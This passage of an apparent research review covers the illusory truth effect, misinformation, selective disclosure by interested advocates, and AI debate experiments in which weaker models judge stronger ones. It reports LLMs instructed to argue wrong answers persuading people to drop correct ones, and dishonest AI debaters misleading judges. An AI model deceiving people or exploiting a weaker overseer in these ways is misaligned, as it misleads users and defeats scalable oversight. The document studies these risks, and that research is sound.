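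They also compared two accounts of what a reader does. In one, she searches her memory first and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing. In the other, fluency can settle the matter before she searches. Let *K* be the probability that she retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the probability that fluency leads her to answer "true", and *G* the probability that she guesses "true" when she has neither to go on. The probability that she accepts a false statement is then:

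knowledge first: (1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

The table uses invented values, with *G* at 0.5 and repetition raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.3.

| | New false statement accepted | Repeated false statement accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, *K* = 0.8 | 11% | 13% |
| Fluency first, *K* = 0.8 | 19% | 37% |
| Knowledge first, *K* = 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Fluency first, *K* = 1 | 10% | 30% |

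The two accounts differ most clearly when the reader is certain to know the answer. Under the knowledge-first account, repetition then has no effect, but under the fluency-first account it triples her errors. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first account better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model assumed that people use their knowledge equally well on true and false statements. But rejecting a false statement takes an extra step. Someone who reads that nocturnal animals sleep at night must recall that they sleep during the day and then notice the conflict. Once the researchers allowed for this, both models fitted the existing data about equally well. They then ran two experiments with 324 people under conditions designed to distinguish the models, such as including obviously false statements.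 The results favoured the knowledge-first model. The question is still open, because an earlier study found an effect of repetition even on claims that practically everyone can check against common knowledge.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* that people can avoid the illusory truth effect if they think about accuracy when they first see a claim. Participants who instead rate how interesting the claim is have no reason to look for mistakes in it.

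### Errors in a later account

In the misinformation effect, witnesses to an event report it less accurately after reading or hearing a false account of it. In a 1970s experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and then asked them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many people later chose that sign as the one they had seen. The online video experiment described earlier is a recent example of the effect.

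Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. The false detail might damage it, or people might remember both details and forget which one came from the event. Some witnesses may accept the later account because they never noticed the sign, in which case they aren't failing to use something they knew.

Witnesses usually resist the false detail if they notice while reading that it conflicts with their memory. They are more likely to notice the conflict if they read slowly or have a reason to distrust the account, and less likely once their memory of the event has faded.

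The same thing can happen with general knowledge. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, gave them stories that contained errors, such as a remark that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people repeated some of the errors, even on questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence. They had been following a story, and nothing in the task prompted them to compare it with what they knew.

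### Searching for more information

People who doubt a news story often search online to check it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that these searches can make people more likely to believe false or misleading stories. In five experiments, Americans judged recent articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers took their most common verdict as correct.

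In the second experiment, 1,010 people judged a false or misleading article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had first judged it correctly, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Of those who had first called it true, only 5.8% changed to "false or misleading". If we count only these two changes, searching would improve a group's accuracy on false articles only if fewer than about a quarter of its definite first answers were right.

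Everyone in that experiment searched before judging an article a second time, so some people might have changed their minds without searching. But two other experiments randomly assigned people to search or not before they gave any answer. Searching raised the share of false articles that people called true by 5.7 percentage points in one and 10.7 in the other. The effect was about the same size when people searched three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checkers could have responded.

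In the last experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. People who saw more unreliable sites believed the false articles more often than people who didn't search, while people who saw only very reliable sites did not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the results, because people with different habits get different results. For example, when people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article used the phrase "engineered famine", which reliable outlets were unlikely to use. Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches with "famine" but not "engineered" returned none.

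Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from a lower decision criterion. People found other pages that repeated the story and became more willing to believe it, whether or not it was true.

Searching doesn't always mislead people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Those viewers were already sceptical, and good information about their topic may have been easier to find. But Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in false articles about COVID-19 too.

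### A persuader who may be lying

Unlike a search engine, which returns pages written for a general audience, a persuader in conversation can answer the particular reason a person gives for her view. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, studied this with an online quiz in which people earned money for correct answers. As they worked through ten questions, a persuader chatted with them and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The current version of the paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), adds results for another model, DeepSeek v3.

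| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the table gives a rough idea of how often people kept their right answers. Without a persuader, people got about 30 questions in 100 wrong. When Claude argued for the truth, it corrected at least 12 of these, or about 41%. When it argued for a falsehood, people lost at least 15 of their 70 right answers, or about 22%. People gave up a smaller share of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but they had more right answers to lose.

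If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, average accuracy would be 68.8%, slightly lower than without it. On these figures, Claude would have to argue for the right answer at least 55% of the time to raise average accuracy, and DeepSeek at least 68%.

Claude may have persuaded people partly by sounding certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement. Claude also wrote about five times as much as they did. These comparisons were exploratory, and Claude may have been convincing because of something else that tended to accompany these words.

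The break-even figures assume that people trust a persuader equally however often it lies, but people might learn to ignore one that often lies. Over the ten questions, people became less likely to follow Claude when it was wrong, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but not when it was right. After people had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

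### An adviser who is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this kind of learning directly. In four experiments, people first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One question was when a jar of sourdough starter was half full, if the starter doubled every day and filled the jar on day 10 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

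To give the adviser a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The researchers warned people that the adviser might be wrong, but didn't disclose that they had told it which answer to defend.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. An adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them to switch, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%. One that had always been wrong still persuaded 61%, even though students rated its reliability at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The three figures were then 90%,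 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no difference.

Students who are nearly guessing have little knowledge to give up, so the third experiment changed the fifth question to the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 out of 100 on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also assigned some to see only a recommendation, without reasons or a conversation. The table shows the loss rate, the share of students who gave up their right answer.

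| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Bare answer, with feedback | Bare answer, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of people out of an answer they were almost sure of. An adviser that had always been right did so with 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figure for the wrong adviser fell to 21%. But feedback also taught people to trust the adviser that had been right, and two-thirds of them followed it when it made its first mistake. The same thing happened to the chess players described earlier, whose AI adviser suddenly became unreliable.

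The columns for bare answers separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of knowing the AI's recommendation. When the adviser had always been wrong and people got no feedback, the recommendation alone changed 16% of right answers, and the conversation changed 48%. Most of the loss therefore came from the adviser's arguments.

People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question they trusted an adviser that had been wrong no less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the quiz, by contrast, people who had resisted Claude once followed it less afterwards. The quiz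 paid for correct answers and had twice as many questions, which may have made people more careful.

The fourth experiment compared the AI model GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. A perfect record made GPT-5 much more persuasive than a mixed one (90% compared with 55% in the last conversation), but made little difference for humans (51% compared with 45%). The human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. They made false statements in 35% of conversations where they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, so their explanations may have undone the benefit of being right.

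None of the four experiments paid people for accuracy, and the first three used students at one university. The researchers also told the advisers to lie if it helped, whereas an ordinary assistant's mistakes are usually unintentional. The results are best read as showing how much a persuasive system can sway people who have no particular reason to be on guard.

### Which knowledge protects

False answers are harder to defend, so an honest adviser should be more persuasive than a dishonest one. Jones and colleagues found that this advantage depended on how confident people were at the start. Across all the conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer was unrelated to its record, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The fitted gap was about 1 point for people who started with a confidence of 50 and about 17 points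 for those who started at 90.

| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 100 | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| 90 out of 100 | 77% | 60% | 56% |

The last column applies the formula *r* / (*r* + *l*) to an adviser that always takes the opposite side. Even very confident people would gain from such an adviser only if fewer than 56% of their first answers were right. In these experiments, answers given with a confidence of 90 or more were right only 55% of the time, because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people, so the adviser would have barely changed their accuracy. But someone who first answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and who abandons right and wrong answers at the same rates as these participants, would lose 54 right answers and correct 8 wrong ones, lowering her accuracy to 44%.

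Confidence protected people in these conversations, but not in the experiment with stories, where people absorbed errors about facts they had been certain of two weeks earlier. An important difference is that Jones and colleagues' participants had just answered the question themselves and knew that the adviser disagreed with them. They had both their answer and the conflict in mind, while people reading the stories had neither. An evaluator can put herself in the same position as Jones and colleagues' participants by writing down her answer and her reasons before she listens to anyone.

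That isn't enough on its own, since Aslett and colleagues' participants had also just given their answers. It seems to help if people can tell why the opposing claim is wrong. When people saw only the AI's bare answer, true answers had no advantage over false ones, even among the very confident, so people seem to have found the weaknesses in false answers during the conversation. Some false answers were so hard to defend that the AI conceded, as it did 54% of the time when it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Without the conversations in which it conceded, the average advantage of truth was slightly too small to be statistically significant, but the link with confidence remained.

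Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers in those fields, but they were no harder to talk out of them. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The finding about expertise may not apply to specialists, because participants rated their own knowledge and few claimed it was advanced.

People also learn from feedback whom to distrust, but this protects them only if the feedback arrives before their next decision. They often ask for advice on questions whose answers they will not learn for years, if ever. Even after feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants also couldn't tell whether a wrong adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. Someone who mistakes deception for honest error may keep consulting the adviser on subjects where she thinks it knows more.

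Most of these experiments exposed people to one side only. They show that an unopposed speaker can talk people out of right answers, but don't measure the effect of a debate. An opponent could remind the evaluator of a fact she has forgotten or point out the conflict she missed. Without feedback, though, she would have to decide which of two fluent speakers to trust, and Jones and colleagues' participants struggled to judge whether to trust a single speaker.

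## Advocates who select evidence and supply its interpretation

An evaluator may learn the truth from two fluent speakers without trusting either, if each can prove what he says and wants to expose what the other leaves out. The conditions economists have identified for this mostly concern evidence the evaluator has not seen, so competition between the speakers helps her much less if she already has that evidence.

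### When opponents reveal everything

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies a decision maker who gets her information from people with a stake in the outcome. They can withhold facts, but she can verify whatever they tell her.

Suppose an inspector should approve a new ladder only if it passed most of its ten safety tests. It passed four and failed six. The manufacturer and a consumer group can each choose which of their test reports to show her, but neither can forge one. The inspector is naive and counts only the reports she sees.

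| Who presents | Reports she sees | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | 4 passes | Approve (wrong) |
| Both sides, each holding all ten reports | 4 passes, 6 failures | Reject (right) |
| Both sides, but the group found only three failures | 4 passes, 3 failures | Approve (wrong) |
| Both sides, each limited to three reports | 3 passes, 3 failures | Undecided |

In the second row, she reaches the right answer without knowing anything about either side's motives. A more sophisticated inspector would not need the consumer group. If she knew there had been ten tests and the manufacturer showed her four passes, she would infer that it was hiding six failures. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally enough when she is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently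 opposed, one of them always wants to reveal the missing fact, so the decision maker needs less sophistication or prior knowledge.

This protection fails easily, as the last two rows show. The consumer group can't reveal reports it never found. And if each side may show only three reports, the inspector sees three passes and three failures whether the ladder failed three tests or seven. Equal time then produces false balance, and unlike Koehler's readers, she has no full count to compare with what she sees.

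Even in the second row, an inspector who had read all ten reports beforehand would learn nothing from either side's disclosures.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which gathering evidence takes effort that an employer can't observe. The employer does better to hire two advocates with opposed interests than one unbiased investigator, because the advocates either find more evidence or cost less. That is a good reason to use advocates in an investigation, but not to have them argue once all the evidence has been gathered.

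### When competitors keep quiet

Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can leave people less informed. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better. The other half will buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug works well for them, or say nothing.

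If both companies say nothing, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals the facts, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because patients who learn that its drug doesn't suit them buy the other. If both reveal the facts, each sells to 34%. Both would therefore gain by colluding to reveal the facts, which would give patients all the information. But each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients get no information when the companies compete.

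The result changes if each company can also publish tests of its rival's drug. Each would then want to do so, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. In general, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that if each party can add any information that all of them together could have supplied, competition can't produce less information than collusion, whatever the parties want. If one party alone holds some of the evidence, the outcome depends on what the parties want.

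Their model assumes that the listener is an ideal Bayesian who can process everything she hears without effort. A speaker cannot drown out an opponent with useless messages, and the most harmful thing a speaker can do is say nothing. These assumptions are close to those behind Good's theorem, and they rule out arguments that make her worse at using evidence she already has.

### Competing readings of the same data

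*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) removed that restriction. In its theory, everyone has the same data, and persuaders compete only to explain it. A persuader offers a "model", an account of how the data came about and therefore what it implies. The listener adopts whichever model makes the data most probable, given what she believed beforehand.

Their main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts with no idea of the entrepreneur's success rate, so she treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The true rate has never changed, so the record implies a 57% chance that the next company will succeed.

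A persuader who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This story raises her estimate to 80%. Averaged over all possible success rates, if the rate never changed, the chance of exactly this sequence is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the rate changed after the second company, the chance is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 8.3%. The false story fits the record five times as well because the persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results.

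A second persuader, who wants her not to invest, can best beat a well-fitting story with one that fits the results even better. The best-fitting story is that the results were bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability, which would mean they contain no information about it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want opposite things and the listener will consider any story, she ends up with the belief she started with. The investor therefore goes back to 50%, having learned nothing from the record.

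Advocates who select evidence and supply its interpretation can make a good judge less accurate. Suppose an arbitrator must decide whether a builder's faulty work probably caused a leak. She knows from experience that it does in 30% of such cases. She also knows that a certain stain appears in 80% of the cases where the work was faulty and 20% of the others. She sees the stain in this case.

| Account of the stain | Chance of a stain if the work was faulty | Chance if it was sound | Chance of a stain overall | Probability of faulty work |
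|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator's own, which is true | 80% | 20% | 38% | 63% |
| Owner's: faulty work always leaves one | 100% | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| Builder's: every leak leaves one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

Both accounts fit better than the truth, but the builder's fits best, so she adopts it and finds for him. Over 100 such cases, she would have been right 80 times by relying on the stain. If builders always persuade her to ignore it, she will find for the builder every time and be right only 70 times. The arguments correct 14 of the 20 decisions she would have got wrong, but reverse 24 of the 80 she would have got right.

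She wrongly judges the builder's account only by how well it explains the stain, without asking how plausible it would have seemed before she saw a stain. If she would have given it a 5% chance and her own account 95%, considering both lowers her probability of faulty work only from 63% to 59%. If she treats the two accounts as equally plausible, that probability falls to 39%, and she still finds for the builder.

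In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on a listener into two parts. The first is what she would gain by replacing her own interpretation of the data with the true one. The second is the effect of then replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. A listener who already interprets the data correctly gains nothing from the first part, and on average the second can only hurt her.

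### How far the theory reaches

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can't think of stories themselves, have no prior opinion about which stories are likely, and don't allow for the persuader's interests or his freedom to choose a story after seeing the data. An experienced arbitrator might have none of these limitations. The main results stayed broadly the same when the researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. Requiring biased persuaders' stories to fit the data better could backfire, because it tended to make listeners respond less to all evidence.

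Competition between advocates also neutralises only the evidence that is open to interpretation. In a trial, both lawyers may have to accept that the defendant had blood on his hands while they argue about what his weak alibi means, so the blood still affects what the evaluator believes. If she will consider only certain kinds of story, competition moves her part of the way back toward her starting belief. She is therefore most at risk of becoming less accurate when much of her evidence is ambiguous, and collecting more ambiguous evidence gives persuaders more to interpret.

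New data can show that a story was overfitted. For his business book *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had beaten the market for 15 years after a long unremarkable period, and described what set them apart. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a leap to greatness explained the 30 years of returns eight times as well as a constant average return did. With almost 20 more years of data, the leap was 25% less likely than the constant average to explain the whole record. But a judge who must rule on a closed file has no later data to test a story against.

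More stories don't necessarily help her either. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) analyses someone who compares her current model with rivals as results come in. Even if she starts with the true model, each additional rival makes it more likely that one will happen to fit the early results better and that she will switch to it. In some circumstances, she never switches back, although the true model fits best on average.

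### Financial advisers in an experiment

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory by having people play investors and advisers. Each pair saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the last ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success stayed constant under each executive. The investor earned more for accurately estimating the current chance of success. The adviser claimed to the investor that the change had happened at a certain time and that the company had a certain chance of success under each executive.

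One possible record was a failure, two successes, a failure, four successes, a failure and a success. An adviser who wants a high estimate can say that the new executive arrived after year 4, so the company succeeded in two of four years under the old executive and five of six under the new one. That suggests an 83% chance of success. An adviser who wants a low estimate can say that the change came after year 8, so the company went from six successes in eight years to one in two, which suggests 50%. At these success rates, the exact record has a probability of 0.42% under the optimistic story and 0.28% under the pessimistic one, so the data barely favours either.

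Investors knew that a third of advisers wanted a high estimate, a third a low one and a third an accurate one, but not which kind they had. In one version of the experiment, they also knew that the adviser had seen only the same ten years of data as they had, so a fully strategic investor would have had no reason to listen. Yet investors whose advisers wanted a high or low estimate ended up further from the truth than those whose advisers wanted accuracy. Because this compares one kind of adviser with another, we can't tell whether investors would have done better with no advice.

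Stories that fitted the data better were more persuasive, and advisers seemed to anticipate this. Those who wanted a high estimate for the new executive tended to lower their figure for the old one, which made the supposed turning point more convincing.

In another version, investors chose between two stories. In the first round, a computer always told the exact truth and a person wrote a competing story. Investors chose the person's story 49% of the time, about as often as chance, so putting the truth next to a tailored story was not enough for them to recognize it reliably. They weren't necessarily careless, because ten years of data often can't distinguish the truth from a good alternative, and a third of the human advisers were trying to help.

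Competition did restrain the advisers. In later rounds, the computer still estimated the current chance of success accurately, but its explanation fitted the data either well or badly. When the explanation fitted well, human advisers exaggerated less and told stories that fitted the data better, and investors were more likely to choose the computer's story. An honest debater may therefore need a good explanation of the evidence as well as the right answer.

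Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth. These included disclosing what the adviser wanted and encouraging investors to form their own view of the data before hearing the advice. Writing down an answer first therefore seems to help less when the data is ambiguous and the adviser offers a neater account of it.

Keeping the data from the adviser doesn't stop him from influencing the listener either. Aina's *Tailored Stories* shows that he can do this by supplying interpretations in advance, without knowing what she will see. He might offer one story that makes a good result look favourable to him and another that does the same for a bad result.

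### Causal stories that leave out a cause

Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) show in *Causal Persuasion* that true but selected facts can mislead even an evaluator who tries to avoid overfitted stories by rejecting any account the data doesn't require. In their theory, a persuader chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a causal story about them, but he can't lie about the data. A naive listener accepts any story consistent with the data. A sophisticated listener accepts a causal claim only if the data rules out every alternative among the variables she knows about.

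Suppose people with MBAs earn more, but only because ability and social skills lead people both to get the degree and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree itself raises pay. It tells her about one more variable, work experience, which does raise pay. Experience and the degree are unrelated in the population, but they are related among people who earn the same, where, for example, those without the degree might tend to have more experience. With just these three variables, the only explanation that fits is that the degree and experience both raise pay. The employee therefore wrongly concludes that the degree raises pay, even though she is careful and every fact she heard was true.

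Her employer now tries to correct her by pointing out that ability affects both education and pay. She accepts this, but among people of equal ability, those with the degree still earn more because of their social skills. To remove the supposed effect of the degree, the employer would have to reveal every common cause, and there could be many, whereas the school needed only one extra variable. If two sides like these have equal time, the side asserting a cause has the easier job.

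The theory also implies that a persuader can never convince a sophisticated listener that an effect runs in the opposite direction from the true one. If she already has a causal model, he can discredit it only if it gets a causal link wrong, not if it merely leaves something out. If it does get a link wrong, revealing one or two variables can be enough to make her abandon it. These limits on the persuader depend on her knowing exactly how all the revealed variables are related in the population, which real evaluators rarely know.

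### Failing to discount selected evidence

People could defend themselves against selected evidence by asking what the speaker left out. Psychologists call the failure to do this "selection neglect." Montero and Sheth (2019) report in *Naivety about hidden information* that earlier experiments found people aren't suspicious enough when a seller withholds information. In theory, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller could easily have disclosed but didn't.

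Telling people how someone chose the evidence doesn't reliably keep it from misleading them. In a 1980 experiment, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed people an interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. The interview changed their opinion of prison guards in general, even when the researchers had told them he was highly unusual. Participants in Brenner, Koehler and Tversky's study of legal cases also failed to compensate for hearing only one side, although they could see that the other side was missing.

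Benjamin Enke investigated the reason in a 2020 paper, *What You See Is All There Is*. His participants had to estimate an average from a sample that left out some of the numbers in a predictable way. Many of them averaged only the numbers they saw. A good number of these people did not seem to think of the missing numbers at all, and the mistake was more common when the problem was more complex. This suggests that people may know about the selection in principle but not think of it while working out an answer.

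A competitor can help by revealing what the first speaker omitted, but not every market has a competitor who wants to do so. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, show that competition between firms sometimes fails to protect naive buyers. In their model, information campaigns and laws that force firms to disclose quality can harm consumers.

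An evaluator who has read the whole file has already considered the exhibits an advocate shows her. If she treats them as new evidence, she may count them twice, as the radiologists did with the AI system's predictions. Two advocates might cancel out each other's selections, but if the file is lopsided and both get equal time, double counting will make it seem more balanced than it is.

### Competing experts

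Courts often rely on an opposing expert to expose weak testimony. Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins tested this in a 2009 study, *Competition in the Courtroom*, in which people solved mathematics problems after hearing from two competing experts. Participants who were weaker at mathematics still did worse than those who were good at it.

The weaker participants improved enough to catch up with the stronger ones when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a risk that someone would check their statements. Having the experts exchange reasons for their answers had a similar effect. These measures were less effective at closing the gap between hard and easy problems.

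This is one of the clearest findings in favour of debate, and it is consistent with Milgrom and Roberts on the importance of verification. People who lacked the skill to solve the problems themselves gained the most. The stronger participants had less room to improve, so the study is weaker evidence that someone who can already find the answer should listen to the experts.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera got a less favourable result in 2008. They gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. If opposing testimony works as courts hope, it should have lowered jurors' opinion of the flawed research more than their opinion of the sound research.

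The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general. They convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, whether or not he addressed the defence expert's methods. In signal detection terms, the opposing testimony raised jurors' criterion for accepting the defence expert's evidence without improving their ability to tell good research from bad. A juror who had correctly accepted sound research could therefore lose confidence in it for no good reason.

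The two studies differ in what the audience could check. An argument for an answer to a mathematics problem often contains a step that even a weak student can follow once someone points it out. A juror who hears an expert criticize a research method may still be unable to tell whether the flaw is serious, and so learn only that the experts disagree.

### Adversary procedure and first impressions

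The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared whole procedures. In a 1972 experiment with Allan Lind, some participants first received cases that led them to expect a particular verdict. Everyone then judged a new case. In the adversary version, two people presented opposing sides, and in the other, one person presented the evidence for both. The earlier cases influenced the verdict less after the adversary presentation.

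This benefit is important because evaluators often arrive with an expectation that has nothing to do with the case. It seems to contradict Schwartzstein and Sunderam's prediction that competing advocates will push a juror back toward what she believed beforehand, but their theory is about evidence the juror already has. Thibaut and Walker's participants were hearing the facts for the first time, so the procedure could also affect how well they took in those facts.

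The experimenters had created the expectation themselves, so weakening its influence could only help. A real evaluator's first view may instead come from a careful reading of the evidence. A procedure that weakens all first views would help her if her view is a prejudice but hurt her if it is well founded.

In a study published the following year, the same researchers had people play lawyers who investigated a case before presenting it to a judge. Those whose side had the weaker facts searched harder than investigators who worked for neither side, so the evidence that reached the judge made the case look closer than it was. The extra searching protects a party whose good evidence might otherwise go unnoticed, but a judge who already knew all the facts would have seen a more one-sided case.

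## AI debates judged by models that can see the evidence

Thibaut and Walker's participants learned the facts of a case only from the people presenting it, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have judged better by reading the file. AI researchers can test this more directly by giving one copy of a model a debate and another copy the source material, then counting how often each is right. In the first successful experiments, the judge could not see the source, and debate lost most of its advantage when later researchers let judges see all of it.

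### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. On average, the quotations could reveal at most 1.8% of the story in each round.

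Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. They started with very little knowledge that the arguments could undermine, since before 91% of the debates the judge put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55%. A judge who starts at 50% becomes more accurate if the arguments correct a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers they overturn.

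When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate no longer did better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing and deceiving for the difference to appear. When people filled these roles, 52% of errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant should do more often. In debate, 46% of errors happened because the honest debater missed an important point, which a more skilled debater should do less often. According to Quanta Magazine, Michael's group later trained AI debaters to win, which further improved the accuracy of non-expert judges.

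In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of story and found that debate helped judges who couldn't read the story. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in those results, the verified quotations helped judges more on their own than together with the arguments. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the evidence the debaters passed on, and the arguments may even have reduced the benefit.

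### Reading the article instead

If debate helps mainly by delivering evidence, it should help less when the judge already has the evidence. Elasky and colleagues read the earlier research this way. They cite, among other studies, two from 2022 in which Alicia Parrish and colleagues used people as both debaters and judges. Neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

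Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models of varying ability judged. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, every judge except the weakest answered more accurately after a debate than with the question alone. But all four judges, including the weakest, were most accurate when they read the article themselves and heard no debate.

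No judge in that study had both the article and a debate. The closest test was a set of five tasks in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters and its only possible disadvantage was less skill.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
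| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

A further task with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, again showed no clear difference (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They regard the two judges in between as the best guide to scalable oversight, and those two gained little or nothing from debate.

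The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error itself. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that information. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that favored the wrong answer.

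These models are far weaker than current ones. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers had trained the models mostly to answer questions, so judging debates was unfamiliar to them and training might make them better at it.

### When both debaters are wrong

In those experiments, one of the two answers was always right. Elasky and Nakasako removed that guarantee by having the debaters write their own solutions, so both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could accept both or reject both. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with the weaker Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were programming problems, which the researchers could check by running the code, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

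The researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, covering every combination of the two kinds of task, two families of models, one or two proposed solutions, and either ordinary speeches or the best of four attempts at each speech. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed solutions did at least as well as those who also read speeches.

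The worst case was the programming setup described at the start, where debate tripled the false acceptance rate to 90%. Giving each solution its own advocate changed only 4.6% of the judge's verdicts on solutions shown without arguments. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if all the remaining changes were improvements, debate lowered the judge's accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

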